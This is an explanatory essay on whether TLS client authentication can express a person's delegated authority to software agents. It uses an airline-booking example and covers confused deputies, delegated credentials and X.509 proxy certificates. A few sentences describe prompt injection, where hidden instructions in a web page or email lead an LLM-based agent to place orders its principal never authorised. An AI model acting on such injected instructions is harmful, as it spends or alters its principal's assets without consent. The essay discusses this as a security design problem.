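# Can transport-layer authentication express delegated authority to software agents?

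## What a service must know before it acts on an agent's request

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts what two machines send each other and authenticates one or both ends of the connection. Delegated authority is the power to act that one party grants another, such as an employee's power to sign for a company. People increasingly grant such power to software. In this field, an agent is any software that acts for someone, whether it contains a language model or is a ten-line script. The principal is the person or organization whose authority the agent uses, and the relying party is the service that receives the agent's request and must decide whether to carry it out. TLS gives the relying party good evidence about the machine at the other end. Whether it can also give evidence about the grant depends on what the relying party has to find out.

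Suppose Alice tells a travel assistant to buy one ticket from one airline, for at most 400 euros, by Friday. The assistant has no dealings with airlines, so it hands the purchase to a booking agent run by another company. On Thursday the booking agent sends the airline's server a request for a seat at 380 euros in Alice's name. Alice is offline and the airline has no record of the travel assistant, but the server still has to accept or refuse the request.

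### Keys, signatures and certificates

In public-key cryptography, each party has a pair of matching keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, from which nobody can feasibly compute the private one. To sign a message, the owner feeds the message and the private key to an algorithm that returns a short string, the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. If Alice signs "one ticket, at most 400 euros", the booking agent can forward the signed text to the airline, which can then be as sure as the booking agent that it came from Alice.

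A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with a single secret key that both sides hold. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) puts shared-key encryption at 1000 to 5000 times faster than public-key encryption. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. The assistant can use a MAC to check that Alice sent an order, but it can't use that MAC as proof to the airline, because it could have produced both the order and the tag itself.

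A public key is only a number, so the airline needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name. The signer is usually a certification authority, an organization whose public key the airline already trusts. Lampson and colleagues point out that anyone can store a certificate anywhere and present it later, even when the authority is offline, because the signature exposes tampering.

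A signature shows only that someone holding the private key signed the message. If Alice has given the assistant a copy of her key, a service cannot tell from the signature which of them signed. A copied message also carries the same valid signature as the original, so the service cannot distinguish a first order from a repeat by the signature alone.

### Who is asking, and who is allowed

Lampson and colleagues separate authentication ("Who said this?") from authorization ("Who is trusted to access this?"). In their model, a guard in front of each resource identifies the source of a request, then checks an access control list, which specifies who may do what.

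The airline's server can establish beyond doubt that a request comes from the booking agent without establishing whether the agent is authorized to make it. The agent may have a general right to buy tickets, but whether it may buy this one with Alice's money depends on something Alice did earlier and elsewhere, which the server can't discover by checking the agent's key.

Software can carry Alice's authority to the airline in two ways. In delegation, the agent acts under its own identity with some of Alice's authority, and the relying party (here, the airline) can see both of them. In impersonation, the relying party cannot tell the agent from Alice. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the OAuth standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, makes the same distinction. Impersonation can still be limited, for example to one service for one hour.

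Much current practice is impersonation, mostly in its crudest form, in which people hand their own credentials to agents. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern and notes that consumer services may then struggle to tell an agent from a human. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that a service often logs an agent's call exactly as it would log the user's own. If the booking agent buys the wrong ticket using Alice's password, the airline's log attributes the purchase to Alice.

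In March 2026, an American court temporarily barred the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI search company, from Amazon. An appeals court overturned the ban, according to *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (PYMNTS, 2026), and in September it let that decision stand, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports the court's view that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. That view addresses whose access it is in law, but it does not help a retailer's server determine whether the user asked for a particular order, something different, or nothing at all.

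### Six questions

Alice's instruction is short, but the airline can go wrong on every part of it. Taking it apart gives six questions.

1. Who authorized this? Alice did. If the airline cannot establish that, anyone who can reach the booking agent can spend Alice's money.
2. Which software is acting? The booking agent. Without an answer, the airline cannot shut out one faulty agent except by shutting out Alice.
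3. What action? Buying a ticket. Cancelling one, or reading Alice's travel history, is a different action even though the same account might allow it.
4. Within what limits? One ticket, this airline, 400 euros. The price is easy to compare with a number. "One" is harder, because a signed order stays valid when someone copies it, and the server has to remember that it has already filled the order.
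5. Until when? Friday. A permission that outlives its task is still there for whoever steals it.
6. Through which intermediaries? The travel assistant, which picked the booking agent. Otherwise the airline has Alice's permission for one piece of software and a request from another, with nothing to connect them.

For South, the central question for any service is whether a given agent may take a given action for a given party at a given time. This question leaves out the limits on the agent's authority and any intermediaries, though the white paper discusses chains of agents separately and finds no clear mechanism for narrowing authority from one agent to the next.

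These questions are still open. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle work "on behalf of" someone, and how to tie an agent's action back to a human's authorization. They planned to start with agents inside enterprises and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, and the airline would see the booking agent as one of those. As of November 2026, NCCoE had posted a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI"), and was inviting more.

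### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The airline still needs answers to most of these questions even if it deals only with booking agents it trusts. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows why with an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file in that directory, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed (SYSX)BILL. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging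 output replaced the billing records.

Every check worked correctly. The compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, and the user was allowed to choose an output file. But the compiler used its own permission to write to a file the user had named, and nothing in the system linked the name to the permission. Hardy traces the fault to a program that runs with authority from two sources and cannot specify which one to use. Someone who lacks authority can get such a program, called a confused deputy, to use its own.

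The obvious fixes had problems. Having the compiler reject names in SYSX would block users with a legitimate reason to write there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. Having it reject BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and by Hardy's last count they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare then added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler declare whether it was opening a file under its own license or the user's. This would have prevented the incident, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two hats, and things other than files also needed protecting.

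Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person in front of it is worthy. File access in Unix works this way. A program names a file without choosing a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

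The booking agent is in the compiler's position. Suppose it has one account with the airline, which it uses to buy and change tickets for all its customers. A stranger sends it a message asking to move Alice's booking to another name. If the agent forwards this over its account, the airline's server finds a valid account with the right to change bookings and makes the change, even though Alice didn't authorize it. The attack is easier if the agent is built on a language model, since instructions hidden in a web page or an email may trigger the request (prompt injection).

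The evidence of Alice's permission has to come with the particular request, and the agent has to select it for that request. Miller and colleagues note that someone with a ring of distinct keys who tries each one on every door can still end up a confused deputy. Likewise, a booking agent that tries its customers' permissions until one works gains very little from having them separate.

### Writing down who speaks for whom

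Hardy's compiler could not specify on whose behalf it was opening a file. Lampson and colleagues built a notation that lets a program do so. They use "principal" for people, machines, programs, keys and connections, but "party" is a safer word for that wider sense.

The basic formula is *A says s*, where *A* is a party and *s* is a statement such as "buy the ticket". Here "says" means that a server may proceed as though *A* had made the statement, even if *A* is offline and has never seen it. Only keys and other channels, not people, can make statements directly to a computer, so the server receives at best *K says s* from Alice, where *K* is her key.

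The second formula, *A ⇒ B*, reads "*A* speaks for *B*". Its effect is that whatever *A* says counts as said by *B* too:

(A ⇒ B) implies ((A says s) implies (B says s))

If *K ⇒ Alice*, an order signed with *K* is Alice's order. New facts of this kind come from the handoff axiom, which lets any party appoint someone to speak for it:

(A says (B ⇒ A)) implies (B ⇒ A)

The justification is that *B* could always have asked *A* to make each statement in person, so the appointment adds convenience and not power. From the axiom follows the handoff rule, which covers an appointment made by someone who already speaks for *A*:

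((A′ ⇒ A) and (A′ says (B ⇒ A))) implies (B ⇒ A)

Certificates work by this rule. The certification authority's key says *K ⇒ Alice*, and the airline already assumes that the authority's key speaks for Alice, so it concludes that *K* does too. That assumption is strong, since the authority could certify any key it liked as Alice's. The paper also concedes that the general axiom is too powerful in some cases, such as when *A* is a group. If every member speaks for the group, any member can appoint an outsider to speak for it as well.

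Let *T* be the travel assistant. If Alice says *T ⇒ Alice*, then *T says buy* yields *Alice says buy*, and the conclusion does not name the assistant. The assistant can therefore impersonate Alice in any statement, including "close my account". Lampson and colleagues advise handing off authority this way only to a recipient one trusts as much as oneself.

For delegation they introduce a compound party, *T for Alice*, meaning *T* acting on Alice's behalf. It rests on quotation. *T|Alice says s* is short for *T says (Alice says s)*: the assistant reports that Alice said *s*, and the report may be false. Two statements turn the report into something with force:

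Alice says (T|Alice ⇒ T for Alice)

T|Alice says (T|Alice ⇒ T for Alice)

Alice delegates with the first statement, and the assistant accepts with the second. Under a further axiom, Alice and *T|Alice* speak for *T for Alice* when they make a statement jointly. They have jointly said that *T|Alice* speaks for *T for Alice*, so by the handoff rule it does. Both steps are necessary because a request from *T for Alice* carries the authority of both parties, and neither should lend its authority by accident.

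The airline can now tell apart four situations that otherwise look much alike:

| What the server receives | What it holds from earlier | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| T says buy | Nothing | The assistant is ordering on its own account |
| T says (Alice says buy) | Nothing | The assistant reports an order from Alice, perhaps falsely |
| T says buy | Alice says (T ⇒ Alice) | Alice says buy, with no trace of the assistant |
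| T says (Alice says buy) | Alice's delegation and the assistant's acceptance | (T for Alice) says buy |

No rule derives *(T for Alice) says buy* from *T says buy* alone. That conclusion also requires a statement by Alice, which the assistant cannot supply however well it proves its own identity. If the airline's rule for charging Alice's card names *T for Alice*, the server should refuse the first two requests. The explicit quotation also serves the same purpose as Tymshare's hats, but without the limit of two. An assistant with a thousand customers has a different compound name for each, and uses its own name for its own business.

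After another delegation and acceptance, the booking agent, *B*, becomes *B for (T for Alice)*, a name that records the chain of delegation. Under the paper's access-checking procedure, a compound name on the access list matches a requester only if both have the same number of links, so a server that lists *T for Alice* and nothing longer will refuse the booking agent. The airline must therefore decide, when it writes the list, whether Alice's assistant may pass the job on.

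Identifying the software is harder than identifying a key. In the design by Lampson and colleagues, a machine certifies which program it has loaded using a digest, a short fingerprint of the program's text. The relying party must then trust the machine's report. An airline may have little basis for trusting that report when a booking agent runs on another company's computers.

These formulas do not include the 400-euro price ceiling. "Speaks for" in its basic form covers all statements, and the paper only sketches a restricted version, which could be limited to reading files, for example, or to one particular file. The paper also allows a party to adopt a role with less authority, so Alice could delegate as a ticket buyer rather than as the owner of the account. A price ceiling would need a finer restriction than either of the file examples. The theory also does not deal with timeliness,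 so it does not protect against a second copy of an order for one ticket.

Lampson and colleagues handle expiry outside the formulas. Each supporting statement has a lifetime, and the conclusion expires as soon as any of them does. In their system a delegation typically lasted about 30 minutes, after which the agent had to get a new one from the delegating party. That suits a user at a workstation, but Alice gave an instruction good until Friday and then went offline. She would have to either sign a delegation that lasts for days, which a thief could also use for days, or leave a trusted program running to renew short-lived ones. Lampson and colleagues proposed such a program for jobs that continue after the user has logged out, but added that they had not worked out the details.

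## What a TLS connection proves and what it leaves out

When the booking agent contacts the airline, TLS runs first. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), replaced the 2018 text, RFC 8446, in July 2026. It is a minor revision that keeps the version number and is compatible with the older text, so the account below also applies to software written to that text.

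The encryption also exposes tampering, and it works even if an attacker controls the whole network between the two ends. The server always proves its identity, but on most websites the client does not, and the site recognizes its users some other way, such as by a password. In mutual TLS, the client also proves that it holds a certified key. The booking agent is the client here, so an airline that wants TLS to identify the agent has to request mutual TLS.

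### The handshake

A connection opens with an exchange of messages called the handshake. With mutual TLS it goes like this:

1. The agent sends a random number and a *key share*, and the server replies with its own. In the classic form of this exchange, Diffie-Hellman, both sides know a number *g* and a large prime *p*. The agent picks a secret *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*. The server picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Each side raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*, which an eavesdropper who saw both shares cannot feasibly compute. The two sides derive encryption keys from this number and encrypt everything that follows, though neither yet knows who the other is.
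2. The server sends its certificate and asks for the agent's. The request can list the certification authorities that the server accepts.
3. Anyone can send a copy of the server's certificate, so the server also has to prove that it holds the private key. It signs a digest of the transcript, meaning all the handshake messages so far. Then it sends a Finished message, a MAC over the transcript under a key derived from the shared secret.
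4. The agent checks all this and responds in kind, with its certificate, its own signature over the longer transcript, and its own Finished message. The server checks those in turn.

Suppose an attacker sits between the agent and the airline, runs a separate handshake with each, and passes the agent's signature along to the airline. The attacker has to use different key shares in the two handshakes, so the transcripts differ and the signature fails at the airline. Lampson and colleagues had warned more generally that a signed statement that "the channel that carries this message" speaks for someone is worthless, because an attacker can copy it to another channel. A TLS signature avoids this problem because the transcript it covers identifies the channel.

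A successful TLS handshake does not imply an authenticated client. A client with no suitable certificate sends an empty list, and the server may either end the connection or continue without authenticating the client. The server has the same choice if it doesn't recognize the authority behind a certificate. The airline's software therefore has to check whether the client was authenticated. TLS gives the client no way to find out whether the server considers it authenticated.

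### How far "speaks for" reaches

Let *C* be the channel from the agent to the airline, *K* the agent's public key, *B* the name in its certificate and *CA* the certification authority's key. The handshake then amounts to two statements:

K says (C ⇒ K)

CA says (K ⇒ B)

The agent uses its signature and Finished message to assert that the channel *C* speaks for its key *K* (*C ⇒ K*). In the agent's certificate, the certificate authority asserts that *K* speaks for the name *B* (*K ⇒ B*). If the airline trusts the authority to certify that name, both statements hold under the handoff rule, and the airline can attribute whatever arrives on the channel to *B*.

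The airline can't learn from the handshake whether *B* is a customer, a travel agency or a piece of software, or what *B* is allowed to do. Rescorla leaves it to the people who design and build each application protocol to decide what a certificate means there, and tells them to specify how the protocol verifies identities.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticize TLS in *InterSAGE*, a proposal for a new set of agent protocols. They argue that a certificate binds a key to a domain name, so the recipient doesn't learn who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorized its deployment, and that mutual TLS adds nothing about the agent's capabilities or how far it may delegate. This is a fair description of the certificates in common use, but the criticism applies less to the handshake, which would work just as well with a more informative certificate, including one that contains a delegation.

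### The airline's six questions

Mutual TLS does best on the second question, which software is acting, but even there it identifies only a key. If the booking company runs three programs with the same key, or replaces one program with another that uses the same key, the airline can't tell from the connection.

The airline learns nothing from TLS about who authorized the purchase. The agent can write "for Alice" in its order, which gives the airline *B says (Alice says buy)* in the notation, a report that may be false. TLS ensures that nobody changed the report in transit.

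The action and its limits travel as application data, which TLS treats as opaque bytes. The price of 380 euros arrives intact, but Alice's ceiling of 400 euros arrives only if the agent includes it, and a dishonest agent could write any ceiling.

TLS helps a little with "one ticket". Each side numbers its records, the encrypted units in which data travels, so an attacker cannot get the server to accept the same record twice. But if a bug makes the agent place the order twice, TLS will deliver both orders.

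Replay protection is weaker in TLS's 0-RTT mode, which saves a round trip by letting a returning client send data with its first message, using a key from the earlier connection. The server hasn't contributed anything fresh yet, so an attacker can record the message and send it again, perhaps to another machine in the same cluster that has no record of the first copy. Rescorla gives purchases and money transfers as examples of actions that could then happen twice, and forbids clients to send anything this way that isn't safe to repeat. An airline should therefore not accept orders in this mode.

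The expiry date on the agent's certificate applies to the agent's key and is unrelated to Alice's Friday deadline. A long connection can also outlast the certificates used to set it up, because TLS has no general way to update both ends' certificates after the handshake, as a draft at the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standard) points out. A client can also resume an earlier session without presenting its certificate again, using a ticket from the server that is valid for up to seven days. Each resumed session can produce new tickets, so in principle a client could keep resuming forever. Rescorla recommends limiting how long this can continue, taking into account the certificate's lifetime and the chance of revocation.

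The airline's connection contains no record of intermediaries such as the travel assistant, which reached the booking agent over a separate connection with separate keys.

### One connection, many requests

The handshake authenticates a connection, and the result applies to every request on that connection. This mattered less when clients made only a few requests before closing a connection. HTTP/2, a widely used version of the web's request protocol, interleaves many requests on one connection, and Sullivan (2022) notes in *TLS Exported Authenticator* that such protocols do not specify which TLS record contains a given message. If the agent sends orders for Alice and Bob over one connection, the airline cannot use TLS to attach a different identity to each.

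TLS 1.3 allows post-handshake authentication, in which the server asks for a client certificate after the handshake, for example when the client requests something sensitive. But HTTP/2 prohibits this, as Campbell and Bishop point out in *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field* (2023). QUIC, the transport protocol underneath HTTP/3, also prohibits it. QUIC uses the TLS 1.3 handshake to authenticate the endpoints and agree on keys, then protects its own packets with those keys, so it gives the airline no more information about Alice than TLS does.

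Even where a server can use post-handshake authentication, Rescorla explains that it shows only that the certificate's holder also has the connection's traffic key. The holder is therefore either the original client or someone that client gave the key to. Giving away the key is a kind of delegation, but by the definitions used here it is impersonation, because the server can't tell the new holder from the old one from the records alone.

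The records also make poor evidence. Signatures appear only in the handshake, and after that both ends protect the data with keys they share. As with Alice's MAC, anyone who can check a record could also have made it. Suppose the airline charges 580 euros and the booking company insists its agent ordered at 380. A recording of the connection won't settle the dispute for an outsider. The agent's handshake signature is evidence only that its key took part in the handshake, because the transcript it covers ended before the agent placed the order.

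### When a proxy ends the connection

So far the airline has used a single server, but many large sites put a reverse proxy in front of their application servers. The proxy accepts connections from the internet, decrypts the traffic and passes each request to an application server. This is called TLS termination, because the client's TLS connection ends at the proxy. Content delivery networks and load balancers commonly work this way. If the application server has its own mutual TLS connection to the proxy, the certificate it receives is the proxy's, whichever client sent the request.

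In RFC 9440, Campbell and Bishop describe the usual workaround and give it a standard format. The proxy verifies the client's certificate during the handshake, then copies it into the Client-Cert header of each request it forwards to the application server. If *P* is the proxy, the server receives *P says (B says buy)* and must trust *P* to quote *B* correctly.

That trust matters because the header contains only the client's certificate, which is public, and not proof that the client holds the key. An attacker who can get a Client-Cert header past the proxy can pose as any client whose certificate they have seen. The proxy must therefore delete or overwrite any such header that arrives from outside, and the application server must accept one only from a trusted proxy, over a link that outsiders can't read or modify. Campbell and Bishop warn that forgetting to delete the header does not "fail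 safe", because the service still appears to work normally for honest clients while it is open to abuse.

They also note that some TLS software loses the client's certificate when a session resumes, so a later request from the same client could arrive without the header. Support for the format is still patchy. A feature request from May 2026, Envoy's *Support RFC 9440 (Client-Cert / Client-Cert-Chain) HTTP header fields*, records that this proxy forwarded client certificates only in its own custom header.

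### Certificates for running programs

Services currently use mutual TLS with each other mainly for workload identity, where a workload is a running process or container. The best-known scheme is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone). It gives a workload a name, such as spiffe://airline.example/bookings, and a short-lived certificate or signed token containing that name. The issuing service first checks properties of the process, such as which machine it runs on. Operators don't have to copy a long-lived secret into every program, and a stolen certificate and key soon stop working.

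*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey that draws on about 80 sources, evaluates standards for identifying AI agents. It rates only one entry as production-ready, SPIFFE together with related IETF work called WIMSE. It classes this entry as an identity layer with no authorization, and says that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". If the booking agent uses a language model, a malicious email can change what it tries to buy without changing its process, key or certificate.

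The survey treats delegated identity separately, as what a person or organization has authorized an agent to do. The agent carries a grant that can be traced to them. An airline could require SPIFFE certificates from every booking company and still have no such grant from Alice. It would also have to trust each company's issuing service, which is easier inside one organization than between competitors.

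Zou and colleagues object that SPIFFE binds a key only to a workload instance. They would add separate signed statements about the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. The airline would learn much more about the booking agent from these statements, but not whether Alice wants a ticket, because that is not a property of the agent.

### "Delegated credentials" delegate something else

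One TLS extension sounds as if it solves the problem. Barnes, Iyengar and colleagues (2023), in *Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS*, define a signed object with which the owner of a certificate lets another machine authenticate in the owner's place. (DTLS is a variant of TLS for messages that may arrive out of order or not at all.)

Delegated credentials were designed with content delivery networks in mind. An airline may want hundreds of machines in other companies' data centers to answer as the airline. Putting its long-term private key on all of them would be risky. Short-lived certificates would limit the damage if a key were stolen, but then an outage at the certification authority could take the site down. With a delegated credential, the airline uses its certificate's private key to sign a new public key, its signature algorithm and an expiry time. The remote machine presents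 the airline's certificate together with the credential, and signs the handshake with the new private key. By default a credential lasts at most seven days, and the only way to revoke it sooner is to revoke the airline's certificate.

In the notation, this is *K says (K′ ⇒ K)*, restricted to TLS handshakes and limited in time. It hands off the owner's identity. The credential has no field for the holder's name, an action or a customer. A visitor's browser can tell that a delegated key signed the handshake, but it treats the remote machine as the airline. Barnes and colleagues caution that the two parties need to trust each other.

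The standard also allows clients to use delegated credentials. If Alice has the right kind of certificate and the airline supports the extension, she could sign a credential for the travel assistant's key, with the credential expiring at her Friday deadline. Until then, the assistant could connect to the airline as Alice and do anything she can do there, regardless of her 400-euro limit. It could not issue a further credential to the booking agent, because only the certificate's own key can sign one.

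### The case for a table of permissions

A good reply to all these complaints is that TLS needs only to establish which key is at the other end, and the airline can keep its own table of what each key may do and for whom. The access control lists of Lampson and colleagues are such tables, and SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines, has long used them too. An SSH client can authenticate with a signature tied to the connection, much as in mutual TLS, and the server then looks up the key in a file of authorized keys. In OpenSSH, the most common implementation, an entry in that file can restrict a key to a single command or give it an expiry date.

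The airline's table might contain these two rows:

| Holder of the client key | May act for | Permitted action | Limits | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norda Ltd's accounting script | Norda Ltd | Read invoices | Norda's account only | 31 December |
| Alice's own travel script | Alice | Buy a ticket | One ticket, 400 euros | Friday |

When there are no intermediaries, this covers all six questions and handles some things better than a signed order would. The airline can mark Alice's row as used after the first purchase, so a second copy of the order fails. It can withdraw a permission by deleting the row, which makes the next request fail. The agent has to protect only its private key, because there is no extra credential that could leak.

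For one agent that acts for one principal with fixed rights, this is probably the best design available. Norda's script fetches the same invoices every night, and a more elaborate scheme would mostly add things that can break. However, the row expresses the delegation, and TLS only selects the row. Someone has to write the row first, and the airline has to be sure that Alice agreed to it, for instance by having her log in and approve it.

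Now suppose the travel assistant deals with the airline directly and serves 10,000 users over the same few connections, with one key. The table can record that this key may act for any of them and hold a separate limit for each. But the airline can identify the user behind each request only by the name the assistant wrote in it, so it must trust the assistant to report correctly who made it.

The assistant is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If hidden instructions in an email to Bob lead it to order a ticket in Alice's name, the row permits the purchase. Alice's limit caps her loss at 400 euros but doesn't prevent it.

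The assistant could instead hold a separate key for each user. Because client authentication belongs to the connection, it would also need a separate connection for each user. This restores the link between a request and a person, and 10,000 keys are not many for a computer. But the assistant holds all of them, so a break-in could expose every user, and it can still use the wrong key. If the assistant dealt with 50 airlines, the tables would also grow to 500,000 rows, each backed by a user's approval. Alice's row covers a single ticket and lapses on Friday, so rows like hers would have to be replaced about as fast as orders came in.

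Current practice is far from this. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that several programs use to get access. Without a separate key for each agent, a server can't use the key to look up that agent's permissions in a table.

Alice's original order would fail even with separate keys. The travel assistant chose the booking agent after Alice went offline, so the airline's table has no row that lets that agent act for her. She can't approve one while she is offline, so the booking agent has to present evidence of her permission itself.

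## Writing the delegation into the certificate

Suppose Alice signs a grant for the travel assistant's key before she goes offline, and the assistant signs a further grant for the booking agent's key. The booking agent can later present both grants to the airline in its client certificate, which TLS already supports. Physicists used this method to delegate permissions internationally for about twenty years.

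### Steve's file transfers

In the 1990s, research institutions began linking their computers into grids so that a scientist at one site could run jobs and store data at many others. The Globus Project introduced the Grid Security Infrastructure (GSI) for these grids in 1997. GSI combined TLS and its predecessor SSL with short-lived certificates that users signed for their own software. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch and colleagues, 2004) made the practice an IETF standard, RFC 3820. Proxy certificates are unrelated to the reverse proxies that terminate TLS connections.

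Their example is an engineer called Steve, who wants to move several large files between his company's machines. He submits the requests from his laptop to a file transfer service and goes offline. The service may hold the requests until after hours. It then has to connect to the storage machines, which have no information about the service, and get them to act on Steve's authority. Steve's private key is on a smartcard, and he wants to enter his PIN only once.

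This is Alice's problem with files in place of a ticket. Steve could solve it by giving the service his private key, but then the service could pose as him for as long as his own certificate lasts. With a proxy certificate, party A delegates to party B without either seeing the other's private key:

1. B generates a new key pair.
2. B makes a certificate request for the new public key and sends it to A over an authenticated channel that exposes tampering.
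3. A checks the request, signs a proxy certificate for that public key with its own private key, and sends the certificate back.

B can later do the same for C, with B as the signer. Neither step involves a certification authority, and A can be offline during the second. Alice therefore doesn't need to know which booking agent her assistant will choose.

X.509 normally forbids ordinary certificate holders from issuing certificates. In an earlier draft, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Impersonation Certificate Profile*, Tuecke, Engert and Thompson (2001) expected readers to object that Steve was acting as a certification authority. They replied that an authority assigns names, whereas Steve only gives his software another way to use the name he already has. As the word "impersonation" in the title suggests, the certificate had no identity of its own, and a service was supposed to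 find the user who had signed it and authorize that user.

The 2004 standard gives each proxy certificate its own name, formed by adding one component to the signer's name. The assistant might be "Alice/4711" and the booking agent "Alice/4711/8302", so a server can tell both from Alice. But the added component may be a random number, which distinguishes keys without identifying the company or program that holds them.

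### Everything, nothing or a policy

Every proxy certificate contains an extension called ProxyCertInfo, which its signer must mark as critical. Software that doesn't recognize a critical extension has to reject the whole certificate.

The extension has an optional path-length limit, the number of further proxy certificates that may follow this one in a chain. Zero forbids the holder to delegate again, and leaving the limit out allows any number. The extension also identifies a policy language and can include a policy written in it. Anyone who accepts proxy certificates has to understand two special values:

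- *Inherit all* passes on everything the signer may do. Tuecke and colleagues write that such a proxy "effectively impersonates" its issuer.
- *Independent* passes on nothing. The holder has a name derived from the signer's, and only those rights that someone grants to that name.

Alice needs something in between, but the standard provides only an empty field for it. She and the airline have to agree on a policy language that can express "buy one ticket, at most 400 euros". She can then sign a certificate containing that policy for the assistant, with a path-length limit of 1 and a Friday expiry, and the assistant can sign one for the booking agent with a limit of 0.

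The rule for combining policies is simple. Let *R₀* be what the server's own rules allow Steve to do. For the *n*th proxy certificate in the chain, let *Pₙ* be what its policy permits and *Gₙ* whatever others have granted directly to that proxy. Its rights are then

Rₙ = Gₙ ∪ (Rₙ₋₁ ∩ Pₙ)

In the standard's own example, Steve may read files A and B. He signs a proxy certificate whose policy covers A and C, and a trusted authority separately grants the proxy the right to read D:

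({A, B} ∩ {A, C}) ∪ {D} = {A, D}

The proxy can't read B because Steve's policy left it out. It can't read C, whatever Steve writes in the policy, because he has no right to C. The proxy's right to D doesn't depend on Steve's rights, so neither restriction affects it.

Tuecke and colleagues point out a weakness in that separate grant. The grant attaches to the proxy's name, and Steve can sign a second certificate with the same name for someone else, who could then also read D. The authority therefore has to trust Steve as well as the proxy.

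Taking the intersection gives Alice the result she wants. If the assistant signs a certificate for the booking agent with a ceiling of 390 euros, the agent can spend up to 390. If the assistant writes 500 instead, the agent is still limited to 400.

### What the airline can check, and when

On Thursday the booking agent opens a mutual TLS connection. It presents its own proxy certificate, the assistant's proxy certificate, and Alice's ordinary certificate, and signs the handshake with its own private key. This requires changes to the software that validates the certificates, but not to the TLS protocol.

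The airline first validates Alice's certificate in the usual way, up to an authority it trusts. It then works down the chain of proxy certificates. For each one, it verifies the signature with the public key from the certificate above, checks the dates, confirms that the name is the signer's name plus one component, checks that the chain is within every path-length limit, and records the policy. It ends up with the booking agent's public key and a list of the policies that restrict the agent. If the airline can't interpret one of the policies, it is not allowed to use any name above that point to authorize the request, so it can't charge Alice.

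So TLS can carry a delegation. The airline can learn from the chain that Alice authorized the purchase, which key is acting, what it may do, within what limits and until when. It can also see that there was one intermediary, but not who it was. Tuecke and colleagues considered adding a record of who had passed authority to whom, but left it out because they couldn't agree on its contents. They disagreed partly over whether the receiver should sign a statement accepting the delegation, a step Lampson and colleagues had required.

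In the standard, Tuecke and colleagues acknowledge two limits on what this achieves. The first is that a server typically validates a certificate while the connection is being set up, before the client has asked for anything, so there is no price yet to compare with 400 euros. The standard therefore requires the server either to have a mechanism that will check the policies later or to reject every certificate that contains a policy. TLS can deliver Alice's limit, but the airline's application has to apply it to each order. If a reverse proxy ends the connection, it has to forward the entire certificate chain to the application, because the limit may be in the assistant's certificate rather than the booking agent's.

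OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, leaves much of this work to the programmer. It rejects proxy certificates unless an application explicitly allows them because, according to its notes, someone could choose the added name component to look like a server's name or add other extensions that grant extra rights. Once an application allows them, the library checks the chain but does not interpret the policies. The manual's sample code represents 25 possible rights as bits and uses each policy in turn to switch some of them off. But its loop rounds down where it should round up, so it applies the policies to only the first 24 rights. The 25th passes down the chain regardless of Alice's policy.

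Tuecke and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard defines no mechanism for revoking a proxy certificate. They suggest that a user could publish revocation information, but Steve would then need a server that stays up while his laptop is off. More practically, they advise keeping the certificate's lifetime short and its policy narrow.

### Why the physicists are giving them up

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which processes data from the Large Hadron Collider at more than 140 sites, adopted proxy certificates on a large scale. GÉANT's *Token based authorisation* (2025) describes how physicists used them. A physicist obtained a personal certificate, ran a command that created a short-lived proxy certificate, and had the experiment's membership service, VOMS, add a signed list of the physicist's groups and roles. The proxy was then sent with the physicist's jobs.

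The permissions in the certificate were usually broad. As Bockelman explains in *The "Token Transition"*, a service mapped the user to a local Unix account and let the client do anything that account could do. *SciTokens* (Withers, Brown and Gaynor, 2019) describes such credentials as intended for general-purpose impersonation. The format had a field for narrower limits, but using it required somebody to define the policy language and every site to enforce it, while mapping names to accounts required neither.

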